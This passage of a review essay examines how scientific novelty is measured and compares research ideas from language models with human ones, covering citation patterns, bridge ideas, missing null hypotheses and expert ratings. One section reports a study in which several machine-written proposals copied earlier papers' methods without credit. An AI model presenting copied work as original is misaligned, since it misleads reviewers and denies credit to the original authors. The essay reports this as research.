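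The citation counts raise another doubt. Li and colleagues show that the index depends mostly on the single most-cited reference, and is roughly

D ≈ d / (1 + b)

where d is (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) divided by the paper's own citations, and b is the citations of its most-cited reference divided by its own. For Kirkpatrick's paper b is about 0.99, so its score could not have gone much above 0.5 even if no one had ever cited it together with its predecessor. For the DNA paper b is only 0.02. The reference it displaced was Pauling and Corey's triple-helix model, which appeared in the same year and had little time to dominate anything. Mandelbrot's most-cited reference has 88 citations. The index can't distinguish a dominant idea that fell from an idea that never rose.

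### The opposite result from 2022

Two of the three researchers had earlier reported nearly the reverse. In 2022, Lin, James Evans and colleagues found that 61% of highly atypical papers disrupted science, compared with 36% of conventional ones. But only 2.3% of papers were highly atypical. Across all papers, the correlation between conventionality and disruption was −0.05, which accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation. The effect was clearer in computer science and engineering than in biology, chemistry or physics.

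Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to different measures. The 2022 paper used the median z-score, while theirs uses the 10th percentile. Highly atypical papers fell from 3.9% of the total in 1970 to 1.4% in 2000 when measured by the median, but atypical papers have become much more common when measured by the 10th percentile.

This is probably not the whole explanation. Lin and colleagues also tried the 10th percentile on papers from 1970, and reported the same conclusion as with the median. They compared the 5% of papers that were most disruptive with the 5% that most strongly developed earlier work. The maximum gap between the two distributions was 9 percentage points instead of 14, but in the same direction.

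The two results may differ partly because the articles had different amounts of time to collect citations. Disruption scores typically take about ten years to settle, and the DNA paper's rose from 0.2 in its first year to nearly 0.8 a decade later. The 2022 paper examined articles from 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000 and counted citations up to 2018, so every article had at least 18 years. The 2025 analysis includes articles from as late as 2020, many of which can't have reached their final scores. Yet the negative slope also appears among its older articles, so citation time can't fully explain the difference either.

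The two studies also summarise disruption differently. The 61% and 36% are chances of disrupting, whereas the later study averages the scores, and these measures can rank atypical and conventional papers in opposite orders. For example, if 61 of 100 atypical papers score 0.01 and the other 39 score −0.01, their average is 0.002. If only 36 of 100 conventional papers score above zero, but four of those score 0.5, the other 32 score 0.01 and the remaining 64 score −0.01, their average is 0.017. The conventional papers in this example disrupt less often but include the most disruptive ones. It is unclear whether the real data look like this, but such a pattern would fit both Turing's paper and the 2022 result.

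Both studies use the double helix paper as a model case, and both describe it accurately. The 2022 study uses it as an example of atypical work because Watson and Crick cited unlikely pairs of journals, such as the *Journal of Geophysical Research* and the *Journal of Chemical Physics* (a z-score of −26.7). The 2025 study uses it as an example of displacement because it ended interest in a rival model of DNA.

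### Criticism of the index

The best-known objection is that citation inflation biases the index. Petersen and colleagues, whom Li and colleagues cite, made this argument in 2023. Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, and a paper with 60 references is more likely than one with 20 to cite an older source alongside the paper being scored. Disruption then appears to decline even if science hasn't changed. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that faults in the data cause the apparent decline. Under the formula, a paper whose references are missing from the database scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, which could have this effect.

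Li and colleagues reply that their result doesn't depend on the trend, because atypicality and disruption are negatively related within each period. They offer knowledge span as a measure less affected by citing habits, and in the December version they show that the relation holds separately for papers with up to 10, up to 100 and more than 100 citations. They also consider whether unusual sources might inflate disruption, since later authors might cite only the new paper rather than trace its sources. That would push the correlation upward, but they found a negative one. These are fair answers to the charge that the index is meaningless, but they don't remove the problem of reference list length within a period.

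Conclusions in this area also seem to depend on how they are measured. In June the group reported that methods are harder to displace than theories, based on the number of years between a disruptive paper and its most-cited reference. In December they reported that theories last longer, this time based on how many of the most-cited papers remained among the most cited from one decade to the next.

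### Two meanings of "breakthrough"

Two older studies support the displacement view without using the disruption index. One, *New and atypical combinations* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2020), tested novelty scores on 230,854 physics articles from 1985 to 2005. It counted as breakthroughs the papers behind Nobel Prizes and those the American Physical Society had named as milestones. The scores of Uzzi and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues each failed to flag a number of these papers as novel, and the two scores disagreed about which ones were. The Uzzi score overlaps with interdisciplinarity, which prizewinning work does not require. Laser-based precision spectroscopy crossed fields, but the discovery of giant magnetoresistance, which won the 2007 prize, came from within one field.

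Fontana and colleagues argue that a reference list shows which pieces of knowledge went into a paper but not how they were put together, which counts against the scores more than against recombination. Diamond and graphite, similarly, are both made of carbon atoms and differ only in how the atoms are bonded. A new arrangement of familiar pieces would look conventional on any score based on references, so Turing's paper could still be a recombination, even if that can't be seen from the journals he cited.

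*The double-edged sword of recombination in breakthrough innovation* (Kaplan and Vakili, 2015) avoids this difficulty by analysing the text of patents. Kaplan and Vakili used topic modelling, which statistically groups documents by the words they share, to find nanotechnology patents that started a new topic. These patents were more likely to come from local search, which stays within a narrow area of knowledge. Economic value, however, came from both novelty and broader recombination. They argue that a narrow focus helps inventors notice anomalies, though it can also make them short-sighted.

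The rest of the evidence fits this division fairly well. In several large databases, unusual combinations seem to help, or at least to accompany success, when a breakthrough means a synthesis that many people use. The evidence is weak in both directions when it means a theory that replaces another, because the 2022 correlation is tiny, the 2025 one may partly reflect the length of reference lists, and the landmark papers are split about evenly.

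Li and colleagues argue from their results that systems such as ChatGPT are good at recombining existing ideas but may struggle to break away from established ones unless developers train them to. They did not test this on any AI system, and their own findings suggest a more hopeful reading. If the most disruptive papers cite conventional sources, a model that tends toward conventional combinations could still overturn a theory. But it would have to look for places where the accepted theory fails, and a reference list doesn't show whether an author did that.

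## Human and machine ideas drawn from the same 11,683 papers

A research proposal usually gives the authors' reasons for thinking a project is worth doing, which a reference list doesn't show. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) used these reasons to compare people with language models. They collected 11,683 published papers, reconstructed the earlier work that led to each one, and had nine models propose a new project from the same earlier work. Bridge ideas, which are motivated by connecting separate literatures or methods, made up 12.1% of the human ideas and between 47.1% and 64.2% of the machine ideas, depending on the model.

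On this evidence, models combine ideas far more often than people do. But the source papers in this experiment were closely related, and connecting such papers is rarely unusual, so models may still miss unusual combinations.

### Reconstructing the earlier work

About half of the papers (5,994) came from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, and the other 5,689 from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences. A language model extracted each paper's core idea, following instructions to identify what was new, how the paper departed from earlier work and what the key insight was. The model then rewrote the idea as a short proposal with a motivation and a method.

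Next, a model picked four to eight earlier papers, about six on average, that had most directly shaped the idea. A paper qualified only if the authors would probably not have had the idea without it, it contributed something specific, and no newer paper was a more direct source. The instructions excluded classic works cited as background, standard tools and datasets, and papers that only shared the topic.

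Each of the nine models then received the titles and abstracts of these source papers, but not the paper they had led to. It had to propose one coherent new idea based only on the sources, again with a motivation and a method. Each model did this once for each of the 11,683 sets.

### Sorting the ideas

Chen and colleagues gave each idea two labels, one for the gap that motivated it and one for the kind of contribution it proposed. They based the categories on American funding agencies' guidance on writing proposals and identifying research gaps, then adjusted them until they fitted a sample of 150 papers.

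The seven motivations, called opportunity patterns, are a contradiction, a missing explanation, overly narrow assumptions, missing evidence, a risk of failure, a shortage of resources, and a bridge between disconnected literatures or methods. The seven method paradigms are synthesis, extending earlier work to new conditions, making something more robust, formal derivation, systematic measurement, building a tool or system, and optimisation.

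OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini assigned the labels. Two of the researchers checked 150 of its annotations. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.84 for opportunity patterns and 0.81 for method paradigms. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers saw the model's label before judging whether it was acceptable and had used the same 150 papers to tune the categories. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the nine models under study, though it gave the bridge label to its own ideas more often than to most other models' ideas.

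### More bridges, less variety

To measure variety, Chen and colleagues used normalised entropy:

H = −(1 / log₂ 7) × Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Here p_c is the share of ideas in category c, and 7 is the number of categories. H is 1 if the ideas spread evenly over all seven categories and 0 if they all fall in one. If half the ideas were bridges and the rest spread evenly over the other six patterns, H would be about 0.82. (Anthropic tracked a similar entropy among its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that run their own alignment experiments.)

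Total variation distance measures how far a model's mix of categories is from the human mix:

TVD = ½ × Σ |p_c − q_c|

This measure is the share of the model's ideas that would have to change category for the two mixes to match. The table gives both measures for opportunity patterns and the share of bridge ideas in each half of the data.

| Source of ideas | Bridge ideas, machine learning | Bridge ideas, *Nature Communications* | Entropy | Distance from human mix |
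|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 14.0% | 10.2% | 0.926 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 34.5% | 0.758 | 0.348 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 35.2% | 0.737 | 0.351 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8% | 24.3% | 0.658 | 0.382 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2% | 37.4% | 0.683 | 0.400 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0% | 36.9% | 0.640 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.5% | 38.1% | 0.642 | 0.436 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.4% | 35.9% | 0.598 | 0.456 |
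| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.9% | 54.2% | 0.568 | 0.512 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.3% | 45.2% | 0.550 | 0.521 |

An entropy of 0.926 corresponds to ideas spread evenly over about 6.1 patterns. Gemini's 0.758, the highest model score, corresponds to 4.4 patterns, and the lowest model score to 2.9.

Total variation distance can also be calculated by adding up a model's surpluses, which are the percentage points by which it exceeds people in each category it uses more than they do. When the two halves of the data are weighted by size, the surplus of bridge ideas alone makes up at least 98% of the distance for every model. Gemini, for example, proposed bridges in about 47% of cases, 35 percentage points more than people, and its total distance is also 35 points. Every model therefore overuses the same motivation and uses the other six about as often as people do, or less.

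Human and machine ideas differ less in their method labels. Synthesis is the central method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5 to 38.7% of machine ideas. The entropy of the method labels is 0.920 for human ideas. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes fairly close at 0.879, with a distance of 0.211 from the human ideas. On both labels, the gap is larger in machine learning than in the natural sciences, which matters for alignment because much alignment research is machine-learning research.

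Low-quality output doesn't explain the pattern. The annotator also scored each idea from 0 to 3 on how precisely it identified a mechanism or limiting factor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60, slightly above the human average of 2.56. At the low end, Qwen3-8B averaged 1.76, and the annotator flagged 20.6% of its ideas as superficial combinations. Another study asked 6,749 scientists a separate question, whether they find machine ideas promising.

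Low temperature also doesn't explain why the models proposed so many bridges. GPT-5.4-mini ran at temperature 1, yet about 63% of its ideas were bridges. Model size doesn't clearly explain it either. Within the GPT-OSS, Qwen and DeepSeek families, the larger model proposed more bridges overall, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among the strongest models in the study, proposed the fewest.

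More reasoning and more information both seem to have strengthened the habit of proposing bridge ideas, at least in Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though either might have been expected to weaken it. In thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the share of bridge ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For a sample of 1,000 papers, the two models also read the full text of the source papers and worked from their own summaries instead of the abstracts. Bridge ideas then rose from 456 to 551 for Qwen3-8B and from 489 to 521 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

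### "Integrate" and "replace"

The bridge label is broad, so Chen and colleagues also examined what the ideas proposed to do. They used GPT-5.4-mini to condense each idea from people, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash into one sentence without the technical details, then grouped the sentences by their main verb. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of machine ideas and 2.35% of human ideas, while "replace" was the main verb in 0.92% of machine ideas and 9.13% of human ideas. "Decouple", which usually means separating two mechanisms that earlier work had mixed together, was the main verb in 0.21% of machine ideas and 2.33% of human ideas.

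If breakthroughs come from displacing dominant ideas, a model that rarely proposes to replace anything seems poorly suited to producing them, even if its references are as conventional as Turing's. But most of the replacements in this data probably involve components of a method, such as one step in a training procedure, which is a much smaller change than overturning a theory.

The two models' ideas also resembled each other more than they resembled people's. The researchers converted ideas built on the same sources into vectors and compared them. The average similarity was 0.83 between Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.72 between Qwen3-8B and people, and 0.78 between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and people. Shared habits of phrasing could explain some of this, but the verbs they used suggest that the models also built their ideas in a similar way.

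### How fair is the comparison?

Chen and colleagues used different prompts to collect the human and machine ideas. The extraction prompt for human ideas was about how a finished paper departed from earlier work, which favours answers about fixing or replacing something. The generation prompt for machine ideas described the model as skilled at synthesising ideas and called for a motivation that synthesised the gap. To test the effect of the generation prompt's wording, they reran Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with more neutral verbs. The bridge share fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the wording can't explain much of the gap between human and machine ideas.

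The task itself might encourage bridges, because anyone who has to produce one idea from six abstracts will naturally look for a connection. The neutral prompt kept this set-up. The original authors had failed experiments, colleagues and years of experience to draw on, and their ideas changed during the work before publication. A fairer test would give researchers the same abstracts and instructions. Chen and colleagues didn't do this, so some of the difference could come from how the projects started rather than from whether a person or a model produced the idea. Their human sample also contains only ideas that passed peer review at selective venues, and researchers' abandoned ideas may well include more bridges.

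The comparison is also uneven because the human entropy pools thousands of research teams, while each model's entropy describes a single model. One researcher's ideas would probably look narrow too. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with an experiment on general idea generation. Over ten ideas in a row, one person covered new categories at almost exactly the same rate as one run of a model. But different people started in different places, whereas separate runs of a model started from similar ideas, and this similarity was greater in newer models. A single model's ideas may therefore be as varied as one scientist's, but the model may still be a poor substitute for a whole field of scientists.

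The study covers one-shot answers from mostly small or mid-tier models, and developers have since released stronger ones. Agents that can search the literature, run experiments and revise their ideas might behave differently.

### Frequent combinations and unusual ones

Whether an idea is a bridge depends on the reason its author gives for it, while a combination is atypical if it is rare in the literature, whatever the author's reason. An idea can be both, as when Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. The paper on valproic acid was atypical without being a bridge. It cited pairs of journals that no one had cited together before, but its motivation was a missing explanation of how the drug works.

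Many of the machine ideas appear to be bridges, but not unusual ones. The concept most typical of them was multi-omics integration, which combines several kinds of large-scale molecular data, such as data on genes and proteins. Researchers do this so often that the practice has its own name. Models produced 95% of the concept's occurrences, although they wrote only two-thirds of the ideas in that comparison. Other typical concepts were in-context learning and diffusion policies (a technique for controlling robots). Chen and colleagues say the models usually take a popular technical concept and integrate it with something closely related.

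The design of the experiment also left little room for atypical combinations. The source papers all came from the related work of a single published paper. Six papers form 15 pairs, and a model that kept to its sources could use only those 15, all of which that published paper also contained, whatever their z-scores. Li and colleagues describe atypical papers as citing across distant clusters of the literature and conventional ones as staying within a single cluster. Sources chosen for their closeness to one idea will mostly come from one cluster.

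An idea presented as a bridge may still draw unevenly on its sources. Chen and colleagues compared each idea's vector with the vectors of its source papers and calculated the entropy of the similarities, which is high when an idea is about equally close to all of them. Human ideas scored 0.72, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 0.67 and Qwen3-8B's 0.65. The human advantage is partly circular, because the sources had been chosen to fit the human idea. Even so, the models' ideas were presented as connecting the literature about four times as often as human ideas were, and the measure provides no evidence that they used more of it.

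Models might make better use of distant sources if someone supplied them. *ResearchBench* (2025) found that models could accurately pick out, from a list of candidates, the papers that would inspire a new hypothesis. But 23% of the errors were missed papers from other disciplines that used different terms, which are the papers an unusual combination needs. Asking for unusual ideas may not be enough either. *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (2025) prompted a model to choose "more exotic" pairs from a list of concept combinations. Concepts in the pairs it chose had an average of 9,712 links to other concepts, compared with 11,718 in the pairs it passed over, so they were still very well connected.

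### The references that models suggest

Studies that let models choose their own sources mostly find that they favor famous papers, though in principle they could draw on a wider range of work. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the citations from the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to fill them in from memory. About 64% of the references it suggested existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the papers' original references.

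In a larger study, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba, Holst and colleagues gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of each of 10,000 papers from all fields and asked for as many references as the paper had. About 43% of the suggestions matched a real publication. Of these, about 90% were in the top 10% of their field and year by citations, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the human rate. A model probably remembers famous papers best, so the suggestions that turn out to be real could be a biased sample. But the gap remained when the researchers compared them with an equal number of each paper's most-cited human references.

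Imperfect memory can't be the only cause, because newer models also concentrate their citations when given real papers to choose from. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, random sets of 30 papers from a collection of 120 on knowledge distillation, a way of training one model to imitate another. They asked for a short review or position piece citing at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the author names were invented, the years were shuffled, and there were no citation counts. The 12 papers each model cited most received 23.3 to 30.2% of its citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice.

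Models from different companies also largely agreed on which papers to cite. Spreading the citations over the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration. Eight experts who completed 53 of the same tasks between them showed no such shared preference, although one expert completed 41 of the 53. The models may have recognised some papers from their titles, or they may favour similar kinds of abstract. Either way, using models from several companies would add less variety to a field than researchers might expect.

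Models look beyond a researcher's own circle more often than researchers do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, masked citation sentences in 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models rewrite them with references the models chose. Between 7% and 10% of the human citations went to the researchers' own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% of the models' citations. Collaborators often share training and interests, so a tool that ignores these ties could bring in unfamiliar work, but it could also just give everyone the same famous papers. The models' references were mostly 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as people's, and in all six models the gap was widest for citations that supported a claim.

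Liu and colleagues also found that models are less critical than people. People cited a paper to disagree with it or improve on it in about 19% of cases, compared with 11 to 17% for the models. When the original sentence was critical, the model's version endorsed the cited work 12.5 to 31.1% of the time. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed this shift in tone. The shift, like the shortage of "replace", suggests that models are weak at looking for places where accepted work fails.

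None of these studies measures whether the references form unusual pairs. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Who Gets Recommended?*, where they asked models for the 50 most important papers in each of four areas of AI. In machine learning, the recommended papers were less disruptive on average than those on a reference list of important papers, and about as interdisciplinary. But these scores describe papers people wrote, and the samples were small because no more than a fifth of the recommendations were correct.

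No published study appears to have calculated z-scores for machine ideas or for the references that models suggest, but much of the necessary data already exists. The GPT-4o suggestions are matched to SciSciNet, a public database of publications. *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026) uses a newer version of the same database, which provides ready-made novelty scores for published papers.

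A preference for famous papers doesn't imply a preference for conventional journal pairs, so the answer isn't obvious in advance. Two popular journals can form a very atypical pair, as the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences* did in 1980. GPT-4o's suggestions also lean towards *Nature* and *Science*, and a list full of multidisciplinary journals could score as novel even if the ideas it combines are conventional.

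The best available hint comes from how the suggested references cite one another. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the citation links within each list. It distinguished GPT-4o's lists from human ones with only 61% accuracy (guessing would give 50%), but from random lists in the same field with 93% accuracy. If z-scores behave similarly, the models' pairings will be about as conventional as those in ordinary papers.

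## 6,749 scientists rate machine ideas built on their own papers

Experts can also rate an idea's novelty without counting references or sorting ideas into categories. In the best-known early experiment, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote ideas, and 79 rated a mix of human and machine ideas without knowing which were which. The machine ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

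Each person submitted one idea, whereas the machine ideas were selected from thousands. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes how. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 4,000 short ideas per topic, and a program removed near-duplicates, leaving about 5%. The model expanded these into full proposals and compared them in pairs over five rounds to find the strongest. The high ratings therefore apply to carefully selected ideas, and the number of duplicates fits the other evidence that repeated sampling gives little variety.

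The advantage disappeared when people tried the ideas out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. Reviewers' scores fell more for the machine ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many measures. The sample of 43 projects is small, but a proposal may seem novel partly because it leaves out the details that would show how ordinary or unworkable it is.

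### Looking for the originals

Gupta and Pruthi tested the novelty of machine ideas more skeptically, by telling 13 experts to assume that each machine-written document was copied and to look for the source. The 50 documents consisted of 36 new proposals from a smaller version of the 2024 procedure, four machine proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers.

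The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier papers without crediting them. Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors about every score of 4 or 5, and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed.

After these checks, seven documents had a confirmed score of 5 and five had a confirmed 4, together 24% of the 50 documents. Two of the four published examples were among them. Six more documents scored 4 or 5, but the earlier papers' authors could not be reached to confirm those scores. Counting them raises the share to 36%. The published counts imply that the score was lowered in six of the 18 cases where authors replied. If the unconfirmed scores were lowered at the same rate, the share would be about 32%. Experts rated only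 two of the 50 documents completely original.

Nobody searched human proposals in the same way, and experts who expect copying will probably find more of it. Whether a score of 4 should count as plagiarism is also debatable, because recombination normally produces a mixture of two or three earlier papers, and the missing credit is easy to add. The seven direct matches are harder to excuse. A reviewer who didn't know the earlier paper would have thought the idea was new, so undetected copying could account for some of the machines' lead in 2024.

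### Five hypotheses for each author

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate machine ideas built on their own recent work, because a paper's author usually knows the literature behind such an idea, while another reviewer may not. They collected 121,640 preprints, 68% in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. They left out arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computing, because language models have usually been trained on its papers.

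OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the puzzle, the factual background, and the authors' hypotheses from each preprint. In the researchers' example, the background is that some lenders make a whole group of borrowers responsible if one of them defaults. The puzzle is why borrowers repay these loans more reliably than individual ones, and the hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure one another. The researchers discarded any sentence of the puzzle or background that was too close in meaning to the authors' hypothesis.

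Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Nineteen were ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o, five were reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, and two were "deep research" agents that search the web. Each author received the five hypotheses that differed most in meaning, with at least two from chat models and two from the others. Authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, the probability that it was true, and their willingness to adopt it.

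Of the 112,101 scientists who received an invitation, 6,749 (about 6%) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI, but people with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to reply.

The scientists rated only machine ideas, so their ratings show which of those ideas they preferred, but not whether machine ideas are more or less novel than human ones. Bao and colleagues used the text of the hypotheses to make that comparison.

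### Reasoning models range more widely

Chat models tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper, even when the models came from different companies. Reasoning models' hypotheses differed more from one another, from the chat models' and from the authors' own. They also covered a wider area when the researchers mapped all the hypotheses by meaning. The researchers couldn't firmly conclude whether reasoning models range more or less widely than people. The title's claim that AI can't "diverge" therefore fits the chat models better than the reasoning models. The newest model of either kind in the study dates from 2025.

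This can be reconciled with Chen and colleagues' finding that thinking mode made two models propose even more bridge ideas. Bao and colleagues compared different models' answers to the same puzzle, while Chen and colleagues counted how often one model used the same kind of motivation across thousands of papers. A model could give an unusual answer to every puzzle and still use the same kind of motivation each time. For the loan puzzle, one hypothesis might borrow from evolutionary research on cooperation and another from the mathematics of networks, and both would be bridge ideas despite being far apart in meaning.

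The tasks and models also differ. One task is to propose a project based on six papers, which encourages the model to connect them, and the other is to explain a puzzle. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of thinking better by switching it on and off within the same model, but they did this for only two models. The reasoning models in the larger study differ from the chat models in training and often in size, so reasoning may not be the only cause of their greater variety.

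### The missing null hypotheses

A null hypothesis states that there is no relationship, effect or difference. According to the study's abstract, no model spontaneously proposes one. The detailed results support a weaker claim, that people propose null hypotheses infrequently and every model does so less often. Even with web search, the deep research agents rarely proposed one.

Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely propose null hypotheses because scientists rarely publish null results. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024 and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. Over 90% highlighted significant results.

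But a calibrated text predictor would only reproduce this shortage, so something else must make models propose null hypotheses even less often than people do. Bao and colleagues think models lose rare forms of reasoning when they compress their training data. Post-training is another possible cause that the study doesn't test.

The comparison may also favour people. O3-mini took the human hypotheses from finished papers, whose authors already knew their results and could have worded a hypothesis to match a null finding. The models had only the puzzle, and when a puzzle is about why something happens, there is little reason to propose that it doesn't happen.

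The classifier that identified null hypotheses also makes errors. It was 99.5% accurate on a balanced set of 2,000 examples that o3-mini had written. If one hypothesis in 100 is null, then 1,000 hypotheses contain ten nulls, and a classifier with that accuracy would make about five mistakes. Such errors affect both groups, so they probably don't explain the whole gap, but they make its size uncertain.

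Models that often propose combinations but rarely propose null hypotheses, which are claims that two things are not connected, would be good at adding links to a field but poor at removing false ones. That fits the evidence that models seldom propose replacing a method and often soften criticism of the papers they cite.

### What scientists want from an idea

The ratings suggest that people also filter out unusual ideas. Scientists value novelty, but they give more than twice as much weight to whether an idea is likely to be true. In a regression by Bao and colleagues, a one-point rise in an idea's probability rating went with a 0.31-point rise in a scientist's willingness to adopt it, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

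They also preferred ideas that resembled their own. The researchers measured resemblance by cosine similarity. An increase of 0.1 went with ratings about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.23 higher for feasibility, but 0.32 lower for novelty. Willingness to adopt rose by 0.13 even when the other ratings stayed the same. Adding the effects that run through those ratings gives a total of roughly 0.23:

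0.128 + (0.342 × 0.314) + (0.229 × 0.130) − (0.315 × 0.123) ≈ 0.23

A familiar idea gets a lower novelty rating, but this subtracts only 0.04. Some of the preference for familiar ideas is reasonable. The scientists had already tested their own hypotheses, and if the evidence supported them, a similar one is more likely to be true. The remaining 0.13 looks more like a matter of taste.

Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt machine ideas, although they rated the ideas' quality about the same as others did. The difference was concentrated in social science, where willingness fell by about 0.51 points from the least to the most cited scientists, compared with 0.06 in biology. Social scientists also gave the machine ideas the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worst in fields where researchers disagree about basic interpretations,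 because there is no consensus to imitate.

Scientists who pick the ideas they like from a model's suggestions will tend to pick probable ones close to their own work. A model that produced more unusual combinations might then have little effect on what anyone studies.

### Thirty-nine million papers

Bao and colleagues tested whether science as a whole has changed in the same direction by analyzing 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They ran their classifier on every sentence of each abstract and counted the papers with no null claim. Over the period, these made up 74% of papers in medicine and 77% in social science. The share had been falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Afterwards it rose sharply in both fields, and more in medicine, where researchers use AI more.

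They also converted each paper into a vector and tracked the centre and spread of each field. After ChatGPT's release, the centres moved away from their 2010 positions faster. In medicine, the spread of topics grew at first and then shrank.

The timing is suggestive, but this before-and-after comparison has no control group of papers that language models could not have influenced. The method for detecting AI finds papers that use it as a research tool or study it, and will miss most authors who only used ChatGPT to write. Medicine was also coming out of a pandemic, which had changed what researchers worked on.

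A study often takes years to get from hypothesis to publication, so a sharp change soon after November 2022 more likely reflects how people write abstracts than which hypotheses they test. A model used to polish an abstract might drop a sentence about a null result, or reword it so that the classifier misses it. Losing null results from abstracts would still harm readers, but it wouldn't show that scientists had stopped looking for them.

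Bao and colleagues also simulated a field in which AI speeds up research but gives different studies the same errors. Their measure of net knowledge, 1 minus the average squared error of the field's estimates, was 0.76 when AI use did not suppress null results and 0.47 when it did. The researchers built the suppression into the model, so the simulation illustrates how much damage suppression could do but is not evidence that it is happening.

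### A quarter of ideas interest group leaders

In the 6,749-scientist study, the models started from one puzzle in one paper, so they had little reason to combine distant subjects. Gu and Krenn asked for such combinations directly in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024). The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their study in November 2026.

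The SciMuse system uses a network of 123,128 scientific concepts. Two concepts are linked if they appear together in the title or abstract of at least one of 58 million papers. For each suggestion, the system gave GPT-4 the titles of recent papers by two researchers and asked it to propose a "creative and surprising" joint project. GPT-4 criticised and revised its own candidates before giving a final version.

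Gu and Krenn invited 267 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, and 110 took part. Each rated suggestions for collaborating with an unnamed colleague, who might work at the same institute or in a completely different field. The 4,400 ratings, on a five-point scale of interest, averaged 2.40, and the most common was 1. The leaders gave 24.9% of the ideas a 4 or 5.

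It's hard to know whether a quarter is a good result, because nobody asked the scientists to rate collaborations suggested by human colleagues. One interesting idea in four might be well worth a busy group leader's reading time. But Gu and Krenn take a high rating to mean that an idea deserves further thought, which is a low standard, since a scientist may find an idea interesting and have no intention of pursuing it.

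The study's most relevant test varied the source of the combination. Some prompts included a pair of concepts that had never appeared together in the concept network but were predicted by a neural network to attract many citations. Others included a random pair, and the rest included only the paper titles. Supplying a pair didn't make the ideas more interesting than supplying titles alone. Pairs with high predicted citations did slightly worse than random ones, though the difference just missed statistical significance.

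So giving GPT-4 a new combination was not enough to improve its ideas. People who publish an unusual combination have usually found a reason to join the two parts, whereas GPT-4 was given the pair and had to invent a reason.

### Can a model recognise a new idea?

Scientists can't rate every idea that a model produces, so developers often use another model to rate novelty. Bao and colleagues had three models rate the same hypotheses that the scientists rated. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension, and most of the models' scores were a little above the middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped.

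In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a larger test called RINoBench from submissions to the 2022 and 2023 ICLR conferences, where reviewers had scored novelty separately from overall quality. They kept only submissions whose reviewers' scores differed by at most one point, converted the scores to a five-point scale, and had a model condense each paper into a short research idea. After further checks, 1,381 ideas remained, with an average of 25 related papers each.

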